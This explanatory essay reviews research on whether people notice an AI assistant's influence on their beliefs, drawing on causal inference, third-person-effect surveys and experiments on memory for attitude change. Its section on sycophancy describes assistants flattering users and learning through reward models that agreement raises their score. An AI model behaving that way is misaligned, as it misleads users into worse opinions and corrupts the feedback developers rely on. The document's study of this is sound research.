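# Can people detect an AI assistant's influence on their own beliefs?

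## What it means to detect an influence on your own beliefs

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. People consult them about symptoms, quarrels, politics and their own plans, and experiments have found that reading an assistant's text can shift people's opinions towards those in the text. Whether people can tell that this has happened is a separate question, and similar questions arose before AI assistants existed. Surveys about advertising and news have long found that people think others are more easily swayed than they are, a tendency researchers call the third-person effect. If something similar holds for assistants, it matters for how companies build them, because developers learn what counts as a good answer partly from users' reactions, and users cannot report a change of mind they have not noticed.

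### Influence as a comparison

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her city should ban cars from its centre, and she ends the conversation more in favour of a ban than she began. The assistant's influence is the difference between what she believes now and what she would believe now if she had not used it. This may not equal the change in her view, since ten minutes' thought might have warmed her to the ban anyway. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, write the effect of information on a person's attitude as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's attitude with the information and Y(0) is the attitude the same person would have had without it. This definition also covers good influences, such as an accurate answer that corrects a mistake.

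"Without the assistant" could mean several things. The woman might otherwise have had no help, run a web search, or used an assistant that set out both sides. The statistician Holland (1986) stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the conversation's influence depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

Whichever alternative one picks, nobody can observe both beliefs, because a person either used the assistant or did not. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and noted that people get round it in everyday life by making assumptions. For example, flicking a light switch on and off shows what it does because the room would otherwise have stayed dark and earlier flicks don't affect later ones. Such assumptions are much less reliable for beliefs, because opinions drift by themselves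 and someone who has read an argument cannot go back to see what she would think without it.

So when she says "it didn't change my mind", she is inferring this by comparing her present view with G, her guess at what she would have believed without the assistant. The influence she reports is Y(1) − G and the true influence is Y(1) − Y(0), so her error is Y(0) − G. She can know exactly what she thinks now and still be badly wrong about the influence, because the error depends entirely on how accurate her guess is. For this reason, Graham and Coppock treat even careful answers of this sort as a measure of what people believe about an effect, which may not match the effect itself.

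We also need to decide what counts as a change in belief. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment with 304 people, scored a switch of stance separately from a change in how strongly people held their stance. A person who answers "yes" before and after may have gone from leaning towards "yes" to being certain of it. An assistant can also influence people by keeping them from changing their minds when they otherwise would have.

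### Noticing a slant, noticing a shift, tracing the shift

Studies of "awareness" often treat three tasks as one: noticing that a source has a consistent slant, noticing that one's own view has changed, and recognizing that the source caused the change. A regular reader of a partisan newspaper may know that it is slanted but believe it doesn't influence him. Someone else may know that her views on immigration have hardened over the past year but attribute the change to experience, when most of it came from what she read.

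An experiment with a writing assistant shows how separate these abilities can be. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to suggest sentences for one side only. Afterwards, the researchers asked the assistant's users whether its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and whether it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

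| Users whose own view the assistant | Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | Said the assistant had affected them |
|---|---|---|
| shared | 10% | 34% |
| opposed | 30% | about 20% |

The group that noticed the slant more often was less likely to report an influence. The question about influence did not separate people's thinking from the text of their posts, and people who agreed with the assistant did accept more of its sentences, so some of the 34 percent may have been correctly reporting an influence on what they wrote. Even so, asking only about slant would have revealed little about whether people felt influenced.

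An AI assistant can still change people's views when they know it is biased. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even when the researchers had told them that it was biased.

Tracing can fail by itself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 120 people estimate what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Participants did this first alone and then alongside simple algorithms, including one that was always correct and one that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points. On each trial they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. Their estimates became more accurate alongside the accurate algorithm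 and more biased alongside the biased one, and the two changes were equal in size when measured on a common scale. Yet participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Perhaps they were judging how much each algorithm should have influenced them.

People also report influences that did not happen. In a 2017 poll of registered voters in Alabama, 29 percent said that allegations of sexual misconduct against a Republican candidate for the Senate made them *more* likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think that most of these voters meant that they supported him anyway. When asked how their attitude changed, people often say what their attitude is instead, which is called response substitution. To test for this, the researchers had a randomly chosen group state their present attitude before answering the question about change. People in that group were 10 percentage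 points less likely to report any change, which suggests that the others had partly used the question to express their present attitude.

Graham and Coppock also tested the accuracy of people's answers about change by comparing them with the results of a randomized experiment. Asked directly about an accusation of sexual misconduct against a little-known Republican state legislator, 87 percent of Democrats said that it made them less likely to vote for him, while 57 percent of Republicans said that it made no difference. In the experiment, some people read about the legislator with the accusation left out. The accusation changed Democrats' ratings of him by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered Republicans' ratings by about two points. Each party group had only dozens of people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern recurred. Across ten pieces of information and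 two parties, the direction of change people reported was the opposite of the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons. That is a poor record even allowing for some true effects being close to zero, which makes their direction easy to get wrong.

The researchers got more accurate results when they instead asked people for their present view and then asked them to imagine how they would have answered without the information. The effects estimated from these answers had the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons, though in 6 of the 20 their size still differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. Some apparent failures of self-knowledge are therefore due to how the question was asked, so interpreting a finding such as "most users said they were not influenced" requires knowing the exact wording of the question.

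### How researchers measure influence

Researchers can't observe what people who used an assistant would have believed without it, but an experiment can estimate the average. They randomly assign participants to use the assistant or to join a control group that does not. Since only chance separates the groups, their average views would have been about the same if nobody had used the assistant. The control group's average therefore serves as the estimate, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the *measured influence*. Many studies also collect ratings beforehand and subtract each group's starting average, which corrects for small differences that chance left between the groups. *Reported influence* is how much people say the assistant changed their minds.

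Those early ratings may make people feel committed to the views they have just stated. Jakesch and colleagues left them out for that reason and asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. But the treatment affected these answers too. Random assignment should have made the groups' true earlier views alike on average, yet the views people recalled differed by treatment, by 14 percent of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average). This fits the older studies that Graham and Coppock summarize, which followed people over time and found that they tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were.

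In a hypothetical experiment, two large groups rate their support for a policy twice on a scale from 0 to 100. One group, chosen at random, discusses the policy with an AI assistant between the two ratings.

| Invented example | Average before | Average after | Start as users recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant users | 40 | 52 | 49 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | not asked |

The users rose by 12 points. The controls, who had no assistant, rose by 3, perhaps because they had more time to think or saw the news that week. The measured influence is therefore 12 − 3 = 9 points. However, the users remember starting at 49, so they report a change of 52 − 49 = 3 points. If they attribute all of it to the assistant, their reported influence is 3 points, which is 6 points, or two thirds, less than the measured influence.

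The earlier formula gives the same 6 points. The control group's 43 is the estimate of Y(0), the users' 49 is their guess G, and 43 − 49 = −6. The formula also shows why a good memory would not be enough. Users who correctly recalled starting at 40 would report a change of 12, and if they credited all of it to the assistant, they would overstate its influence by 3. To get the answer right, they would have to know how far they would have drifted without the assistant. The control group provides an estimate of that drift, which nobody has in ordinary life.

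All of these figures describe groups. An average influence of 9 points could mean that every user moved by 9 points, that a third of them moved by 27 and the rest not at all, or that most rose steeply while some fell. Holland states that because the effect on one person is impossible to observe, the statistical approach estimates an average effect over many people instead.

The swap limits what we can conclude about self-knowledge. In the experiment on social media posts, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant later said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. About one person in ten changing their answer would be enough to produce that gap, so many of the participants who denied any influence may have been right, at least in thinking that the assistant hadn't changed which side they took. Evidence that people miss influences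 has to come from comparing groups. Reports of influence might stay low where measured influence is high, or they might vary with something other than measured influence, as they did in the experiment with the dots.

### Sycophancy, ratings and reward models

The question matters in practice because assistants can have slants that are not obvious. One is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reserve the word for affirming a user's stance when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement, and they note that others include emotional validation and excessive praise. Under either definition, a sycophantic assistant favours the views the user already holds, and users in the writing experiment were worst at noticing a slant when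 it matched their own opinion.

A *satisfaction signal* is any reaction that a developer takes as a sign that an answer was good, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a vote for one answer over another, or a return visit the next day. These signals are easy to collect in large numbers, and they reflect what someone thought of an answer at the time. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its model's behaviour had worsened because it gave short-term preference signals too much weight in training.

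A *reward model* turns such preferences into a score. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a model to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a gap of one point means that they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If the people comparing answers tend to favour those that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the assistant can then learn that agreeing raises its score whether or not the user is right.

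Researchers dispute how much of the sycophancy in present models comes from this route. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began. Preference training increased sycophancy in 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

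Developers who hope user feedback will correct sycophancy are relying on users to notice it. Users who realize that an answer flattered them into a worse opinion can mark it down or complain, but those who don't realize it have good reason to rate the answer highly, because they now hold that opinion. Their thumbs-up looks the same in the data as one for a true answer.

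## Surveys that ask people to compare themselves with others

In many studies of how people judge what influences them, researchers ask participants how much a message affects them and how much it affects other people. They have asked this about advertisements, television news, pornography and political campaigns, and more recently have asked similar questions about ChatGPT. The answers show only the influence people report, with no control group to check them against.

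### The third-person effect

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, Davison (1983) proposed that most people who encounter a persuasive message in the mass media expect it to affect others more than themselves. He added that people sometimes act on this expectation and suggested that it may help explain why people fear heretical propaganda.

One of Davison's examples, which Monck (2007) quotes in *The Third Person Effect*, came from two American opinion surveys in 1945. Nearly four out of five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. Yet over half in one of the surveys expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. If what people said about themselves was accurate, attitudes had changed little and people were overestimating the effect on others. Davison also raised the opposite possibility,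 that "we underestimate effects on ourselves".

Later surveys usually have people rate the effect on themselves and the effect on others on the same scale. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of drink-driving advertisements in which participants rated how far "you yourself would be influenced" and how far "other drivers in general" would be. Researchers then subtract the rating for oneself from the rating for others and count a positive difference as a third-person effect.

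Studies find this difference very reliably. An early meta-analysis of 121 effects from 32 published and unpublished studies found an average effect of r = .50. An r of zero would mean that people gave themselves and others the same ratings on average, and by the usual conversion .50 is a gap of a little more than one standard deviation. The gap was larger among college students than among other people, and larger in nonrandom samples than in random ones. Students may think they are smarter than everyone else, in which case studies that rely on students exaggerate the gap in the wider population.

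Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, pooled 372 effects from 106 studies in 60 papers. The gap between how much people thought a message influenced others and how much they thought it influenced them held up regardless of the procedure researchers used. It varied with whether being influenced would be desirable, whether the "others" seemed vulnerable, whether the question depicted them as similar to the respondent, and whether they were a likely audience for the message. For example, Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, found that people thought cigarette advertisements affected the general public more than their own friends.

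Some of this is reasonable, since an advertisement can't do much to people who never see it, and anyone estimating its effect on others should consider whether those others are in its audience. The gap changes most with desirability, which is harder to explain as reasonable judgment.

### When it seems good to be influenced

Meta-analyses often express the gap as d, the rating for others minus the rating for oneself, in standard deviations. Sun and colleagues found an average d of 0.86 for messages that it seems bad to be influenced by and 0.65 for ambiguous ones. For messages that it seems good to be influenced by, d was −0.17, though the true figure could have been zero. The averages for undesirable and desirable messages therefore differed by about one standard deviation. The earlier meta-analysis also tested desirability and found no significant difference, but it included only a third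 as many effects.

The usual explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to see oneself in a good light. Most people don't want to think they buy things because of a jingle, so they say that jingles work on others. It is more flattering to be moved by an advertisement that urges parents to spend more time with their children. If self-enhancement is the cause, the gap should reverse for messages like that, with people reporting *more* influence on themselves than on others. Researchers call this the first-person effect.

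Neither Sun and colleagues nor a 2017 meta-analysis of advertising studies by Eisend found a reliable reversal. Moser and colleagues suspected that the messages Sun and colleagues classed as "desirable" were too mixed. For example, a listener may agree with the message of a rap song against violence but report no influence because he dislikes rap. They therefore reanalysed the advertising studies alone, reasoning that every advertisement is meant to persuade. They then examined the public service announcements in Eisend's data, such as advertisements against drugs or dangerous driving.

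| Type of message | Number of effects | Average gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, undesirable to be influenced by | 27 | 0.83 |
| Advertisements, ambiguous | 5 | 0.53 |
| Advertisements, desirable to be influenced by | 7 | −0.47 |
| Public service announcements | 33 | −0.16 |

Both reversals were statistically significant, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the ordinary third-person effect. The larger one rests on seven effects. The smaller one has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.27 to −0.04, and it depends on which studies are included. Eisend's own average for public service announcements, from 170 effects in 30 studies, was −0.09. Moser and colleagues got −0.16 after reading each study and leaving out those they judged unsuitable. This is reasonable, but it makes it easier for researchers who expect a reversal to find one. It is safer to conclude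 that the gap roughly disappears when being influenced looks good, and may reverse slightly.

Even the disappearance suggests that people report influence partly according to how it would reflect on them. They may instead be more open to messages whose aims they share, in which case their answers would track a real difference. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It is also not entirely clear what respondents take "influence" to mean. Moser and colleagues point out that someone who never drinks has no drink-driving to give up, so that person's rating of zero may be accurate. Another study in their analysis used anti-smoking advertisements, and most of its participants were non-smokers. In some studies, admitting to being influenced would also mean admitting to past bad behaviour, which gives people a reason to deny the influence even when the message is admirable.

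### The bias blind spot

Related surveys asked people about flaws in their own thinking. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. They also rated their parents as less susceptible than the average American.

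Stanford students might be justified in thinking they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 (5.05 for themselves, 5.85 for classmates), and the difference was significant for only four of the eight biases when each was taken separately.

This second survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). On these, the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates, though the difference could have been chance. Pronin and colleagues' explanation is that people find out about these failings. Someone who keeps putting off an essay knows it at the time, and someone who planned badly learns it when the deadline passes, but nothing similar happens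 to someone who has judged a piece of evidence unfairly.

To test this, Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport about a wider range of biases, and had six psychology students rate how aware people eventually become of each one. For biases that people seldom become aware of, travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than the average traveller. For biases that people do eventually notice, the difference was almost zero (0.04). However, the hard-to-notice biases also tended to be more embarrassing, and sorting the biases by embarrassment instead gave much the same result. The survey therefore can't show how much of the blind spot comes from failing to see a bias and how much from not wanting to have it. Pronin and colleagues think the two reinforce each other.

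Telling people about a bias did little to make them see it in themselves. In a follow-up, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them came out better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people rate themselves as better than average, and had to say how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too generously. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. Some of these students may well have been right, but since nearly nine in ten of the group had rated themselves above average, more of them might have been expected to doubt their ratings.

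If awareness is part of the explanation, an assistant's influence on opinions is probably among the biases that people seldom notice. A user who has picked up a slanted view of immigration policy rarely sees evidence of it as obvious as a missed deadline.

### What a gap cannot show

Suppose a woman rates an assistant's influence on a scale from 1 to 7 and answers "me 3, others 5". It is tempting to conclude that she underestimates its influence on her. But her gap of 2 is the sum of three things:

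gap = true difference + overrating of others + underrating of herself

Any one of these could explain all of it, as the invented cases below show. She gives the same two ratings in each.

| Invented case | True influence on her | True influence on others |
|---|---|---|
| She underrates herself | 5 | 5 |
| She overrates others | 3 | 3 |
| She is right about both | 3 | 5 |
| She underrates herself and others equally | 5 | 7 |

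In the last case, she gets the gap between herself and others exactly right, yet she is as wrong about herself as in the first. A man who answers "me 3, others 3" shows no third-person effect, but if the true figures are 6 and 6, he is missing half of the influence on him. A first-person effect doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since someone who answers "me 5, others 3" may still be rating herself too low.

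We can learn a little more from a group's answers. Suppose the true influences on four people are 1, 2, 2 and 7, which average 3. The other three people average 3.67 for the person at 1 and 3.33 for each person at 2, so three of the four are right to say that others are more influenced than they are. The person at 7 would be wrong to say so, because the other three average 1.67. But if all four people rate accurately, their ratings of "others" average (3.67 + 3.33 + 3.33 + 1.67) ÷ 4 = 3, the same as their ratings of "me".

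Most people can be right that they are less susceptible than average. But if a population's average rating for "others" is higher than its average rating for "me", and everyone uses the scale in the same way, some of the ratings must be wrong. A gap between these averages in a representative sample therefore points to a mistake, though it doesn't show whether people underrate themselves or overrate others. When a sample of students rates "the average American", a gap may not reflect a mistake at all, because the two groups may really differ.

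*Of principles and pens* (Steinman and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 105 trainee doctors in internal medicine about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said that promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought that other physicians were similarly unaffected. Both majorities could be right, although people often read these figures as proof of self-deception. If 61 of every 100 doctors are unaffected, the other 39 are affected, so doctors in general are not immune.

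*Knowledge, beliefs and attitudes of physicians in low and middle-income countries*, a systematic review, reports that doctors in poorer countries also recognize that drug companies may influence prescribing but think they are less prone to it themselves. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* describes a survey of 446 physicians in the Turkish city of Izmir, in which nearly two-thirds thought their prescribing was unaffected, although nearly half saw sales representatives for 15 minutes or more every day.

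*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, another systematic review, reports a strong correlation between the amount of gifts doctors received and their belief that contact with sales representatives did not influence their prescribing. If denials came mostly from doctors with little exposure, one would expect a negative correlation. Still, this result does not show that the gifts influenced prescribing, since doctors who feel immune may see less reason to refuse them.

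*Parents' Perceptions of Children's Exposure to Unhealthy Food Marketing* describes a 2014 British study of 42 parents that calls for the same caution. Interviewers told the parents that over 40 percent of children are likely to want unhealthy food after seeing it advertised online. All 42 accepted that this was possible, yet most said their own children would not be affected. If their children were typical, about 17 parents would have had children who were affected and about 25 would not, so most of the parents could have been right. If 35 parents had said their own children would not be affected, at least ten or so would have been wrong, but there would be no way to tell from the interviews which ones.

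Some people also have good grounds for thinking themselves less susceptible. Someone who uses an assistant only to convert recipes gives it few chances to change her politics. Lyons and Sun, writing in *Another Point of View* (2023), a collection of responses to a review of third-person research, warn that the usual measure may pick up real differences between people, such as their interest in a topic, along with any misperception. In the same collection, Meirick describes an experiment with polling information that measured actual changes of opinion. Participants underestimated the effect on themselves and overestimated it on others.

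Meirick also points out that a scale from "no influence" to "a lot" does not record direction, so it cannot distinguish a voter won over by an advertisement from one repelled by it. When he used two-way scales, people who had seen an advertisement for the opposing side's candidate said on average that it made them like that candidate less. Someone who feels that an assistant's obvious flattery put him off an idea might likewise report a strong influence, but in the opposite direction from what a researcher had in mind.

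### Surveys about generative AI

Researchers have since asked people to make similar comparisons about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound). The questions were about benefit, risk, use and authorship, which are different from whether an assistant changed someone's mind.

In a national survey of 1,004 people in the United States, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025, *I see a double-edged sword*) found that respondents tended to believe they would benefit more than others from ChatGPT's positive influence. This is called a first-person effect, and the wording of the question encouraged it, because the influence was good by definition.

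Respondents also rated themselves as better than others at using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently. This gap in rated skill varied with how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT but not with how much they actually knew. That is some evidence that the gap doesn't reflect a real advantage, though knowing facts about ChatGPT may be a different skill from reading its answers critically. People's belief that they are more skilled than others may also affect policy, since those with a larger gap were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support programmes that teach people how to use it.

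For risk, the gap is reversed. In *Exploring the Antecedents of Risk Perception toward Generative AI*, 曾, 李 and 吳 analysed answers from 979 people in a 2024 survey of internet use in Taiwan. Generation X, millennials and Generation Z all thought AI's risks affected others much more than themselves. Experience with ChatGPT did not predict the size of this gap in any generation. Greater knowledge of AI was associated with a smaller gap, but only in Generation X. In contrast to the American result on skill, the gap did not predict support for legal regulation in any generation.

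The two surveys fit the older finding about desirability, since people claimed more than their share of the benefits and less than their share of the risks. The surveys also differ in country and wording, so desirability may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, an assistant that gives someone a new view of a problem could count as either a benefit or a risk, so the same user might report more influence than others in one survey and less in the other. Risk is also a broad word, and people worried about AI may be thinking of their jobs or of fraud rather than their opinions.

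Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, showed people examples of tools that alter a person's messages, voice or appearance on video, and asked how likely they and others were to use such tools. In a representative British sample of 477 people, the average rating was 2.80 out of 5 for oneself and 3.73 for others. Each participant answered both questions, so the contrast between the questions might have encouraged different answers. In a second survey, of 765 people in the United States, each participant rated either their own likely use or other people's. The gap remained, with ratings of 40 out of 100 for oneself and 71 for others.

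Both samples represented national populations, so if everyone had been accurate, the averages for "me" and "others" should have been about equal, as in the village of four. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use these tools. But the surveys did not record anyone's actual use, and participants who understated their own likely use would have produced the same gap. Some may also have taken the question about others to mean whether *anyone* would use the tools, which makes a high rating easy to justify.

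The American survey also asked how acceptable it was to use each tool. Each 10-point increase in acceptability was associated with an increase of about 8 points in likelihood of use when people rated themselves, but only about 3 points when they rated others. Respondents seem to have assumed that their own principles would guide their use of the tools more than other people's principles would guide theirs. These findings are not direct evidence about persuasion, because a person can use a tool every day without adopting its views, or adopt a view after a single conversation.

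The comparison most relevant to influence is about authorship. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants, which found that people rated their own contribution to work produced with ChatGPT as higher than other people's. They believed that they mainly used ChatGPT for inspiration while others used it to outsource the task, so they judged their own use to be more acceptable. According to Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work*, the researchers see this as a sign that people are blind to how much the technology affects their work. The gap could also arise if people judge their own contribution correctly and underrate other people's.

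Someone who asks ChatGPT for ideas and then writes every sentence herself can truthfully claim most of the work, even if the opinion she defends came from ChatGPT. The people in these studies who said they used it mainly for inspiration were claiming credit for the result, but taking inspiration from an assistant is one way it could change what they think.

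## Experiments on persuasion and self-knowledge before AI assistants

Experiments can settle whether people overrate a message's effect on others or underrate its effect on themselves, which surveys can't. To do this, researchers must measure how much people's opinions changed and also ask them how much they think their own opinions changed. Psychologists have compared measured and perceived changes since the 1970s, using essays, articles and group discussions, and have also studied why people lose track of changes in their own opinions.

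### Reported change and measured change

Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, randomly divided 96 students at a British university into two groups. Students in the control group rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about Princess Diana's death in a 1997 car crash, including one that she had faked her own death. They also rated how much other students at the university would agree.

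The second group first read eight points suggesting that the crash was no accident, for example that witnesses had heard a bang just before it. These students then rated the same five statements four times, giving their own current view, their own view before reading, their classmates' probable current view, and their classmates' probable view before reading. The order of the four ratings varied from student to student.

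The control group's average agreement was 1.75 and the readers' was 2.68, so the measured influence was 0.93 points. But the readers recalled starting at 2.53, so by their own account they had changed by only 0.15 points. They thought their classmates had moved by 0.71 points.

The readers and their classmates came from the same student body, so the text should have moved both about equally. But the readers estimated that their classmates had changed 0.56 points more than they themselves had. Compared with the measured figure, they underestimated their own change by 0.78 points and their classmates' by 0.22, and the second error was small enough to be chance. The third-person effect in this experiment therefore came entirely from readers underestimating their own change.

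An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004), reports three similar experiments in New Zealand. In the first, 65 students rated their views on gun control, then returned a week later to read an article defending gun ownership. This experiment had no control group, so its measure of attitude change is the change in the students' views over the week. The other two used control groups and texts about fossil fuels.

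| What people read | Change they saw in themselves | Measured change | Change they saw in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of gun ownership | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Defence of fossil fuels | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Case against fossil fuels | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Conspiracy theories about Diana | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

People reported between a sixth and three fifths of the change in their own views, while their estimates for others were much more accurate. Douglas and Sutton expected readers to exaggerate how much the case against fossil fuels had affected them, because most people would think it good to be persuaded by it. These readers reported more change than those in the other experiments, but still less than the researchers measured.

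The evidence from the two fossil fuel experiments is weaker than the table suggests. Readers' error about their own change equals the gap between the starting point they recalled and the control group's average. For the defence of fossil fuels, readers recalled 2.24 and the control group averaged 1.91, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. For the case against them, the figures were 5.85 and 5.63, a gap that could easily be chance. Douglas and Sutton report stronger results for both, but their tests appear to treat the control group's average as exact, even though it came from fewer than 50 people. The gun control and Diana experiments provide stronger evidence, although in the gun control experiment some students may have taken "before reading the material" to mean a few minutes earlier instead of the previous week.

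The researchers also asked people the usual survey question, how much the text would influence them and others. In two of the three earlier experiments, the self-other gap in those answers had almost no correlation with the self-other gap in the changes people saw when they compared views before and after. A person can therefore look self-aware on one measure and not on the other, which fits Graham and Coppock's finding that the wording of such questions matters a great deal.

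Older experiments disagree about whether people judge a message's effect more accurately for themselves or for others. In a 1991 experiment described by Douglas and Sutton, the communication researcher Albert Gunther had people read a negative newspaper article about an American police chief and compared their attitudes with those of a control group. People's estimates of the article's effect on themselves were closer to the measured effect than their estimates for others were. A 1988 experiment on defamatory messages found the reverse. Both experiments measured perceived change on a different scale from attitudes, so someone who says that an article moved them "+2" may not mean two points on the attitude scale. Douglas and Sutton designed their method to remove this problem, but it asks people for their present and past opinions side by side, which may encourage them to make the two agree.

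### How memory hides a change of mind

If people misjudge what they used to believe, the cause should lie in how they remember their opinions. High school students made especially large errors of this kind in a 1973 experiment by the psychologists Goethals and Reckman, described in PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*. The students first gave their opinions on bussing, the American policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who shared an opinion met in small groups to discuss it. In each group, someone secretly working for the researchers argued persuasively for the other side.

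The students' opinions shifted towards that person's. When asked to recall their original answers, the students gave ones closer to their new opinions, and those who had originally supported bussing remembered having opposed it. They also said that the discussion had not changed their views much and had, if anything, confirmed what they already thought. A control group that had no discussion recalled its earlier answers accurately, so two weeks of ordinary forgetting cannot explain the errors.

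Three years earlier, Bem and McConnell had asked people to write essays against their own views. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) confirmed in a replication across 39 laboratories that such essays shift opinions on average. When Bem and McConnell's participants recalled their original opinions, their answers closely matched the opinions they held after writing. The two researchers took this to mean that people experience the old and new opinions as the same. Critics proposed instead that the order of the questions had pressured participants to sound consistent.

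More recent experiments make that explanation less likely. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and recruited 128 who answered firmly one way or the other. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, each student read a text of nearly 2,000 words arguing for a randomly assigned side. The students rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to reproduce the answer they had given at the start of term. A second experiment with 117 students used nearly the same procedure. The researchers arranged the ratings so that 1 means complete confidence in the side a student started on, 5 means unsure, and 9 means complete confidence in the opposite side.

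| Text the students read | Belief at start of term | Belief after reading | Starting belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed their belief (first experiment) | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supported their belief (first experiment) | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Opposed their belief (second experiment) | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supported their belief (second experiment) | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text shifted by about 1.8 points, but by only 0.44 points when measured from the answers they remembered giving beforehand. The second experiment gave almost the same result, with the change measured from memory again about a quarter of the actual change.

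Several weeks is long enough to forget a rating, and students who read a supporting text misremembered theirs by about 0.4 points. Those who read an opposing text misremembered by about 1.3 points after the same wait. The small drift among readers of supporting texts is probably a statistical effect of selecting people who had given firm answers, some of whom would have given milder ones on another day whatever they read. Comparing the two groups accounts for this effect and gives an estimate of about 1.4 points for the influence of reading an opposing text instead of a supporting one.

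Students who understood the text better, as measured by recognizing its sentences or listing its arguments, were no better at recalling their earlier belief. Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because most students have no children and so were unlikely to be strongly committed to a view on it, which may have made errors more likely. They also report that reversing the order of the two questions in later research made no difference to either answer. This counts against the idea that people state a present view and then adjust the past one to look consistent.

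Two main accounts explain why memory errs in this way. The first is that people assume their opinions are stable, so they work out what they used to think from what they think now. This assumption is often right, which may be why people rely on it. The second is that people build an answer from whatever comes to mind most easily, which is mostly the content of the text if they have just read a long one. The accounts differ about people who expect to have changed. Someone who has just finished a course may assume that she used to know very little about the subject, and so exaggerate how much she has learned.

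People sometimes overstate how much their views have changed. In some studies, people who read evidence on both sides of a controversy reported that their original views had become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that this effect appears mostly when researchers ask people how their attitudes changed, and tends to disappear when researchers compare ratings taken before and after the reading.

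In a later experiment by the same group, reported in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2024), participants read a text that opposed their belief about television violence. Those who first saw and confirmed their answer from several weeks earlier then reported a current belief closer to it. The reminder therefore undid some of the persuasion as well as correcting their memory. This complicates any plan to measure an influence by showing people a record of what they used to think.

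### Explaining one's own judgements

Someone can remember an old opinion correctly and still be unable to explain what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known argument that people are poor at such explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, someone who explains why she preferred one candidate mostly works out what would plausibly make a person prefer that candidate, much as an outside observer would.

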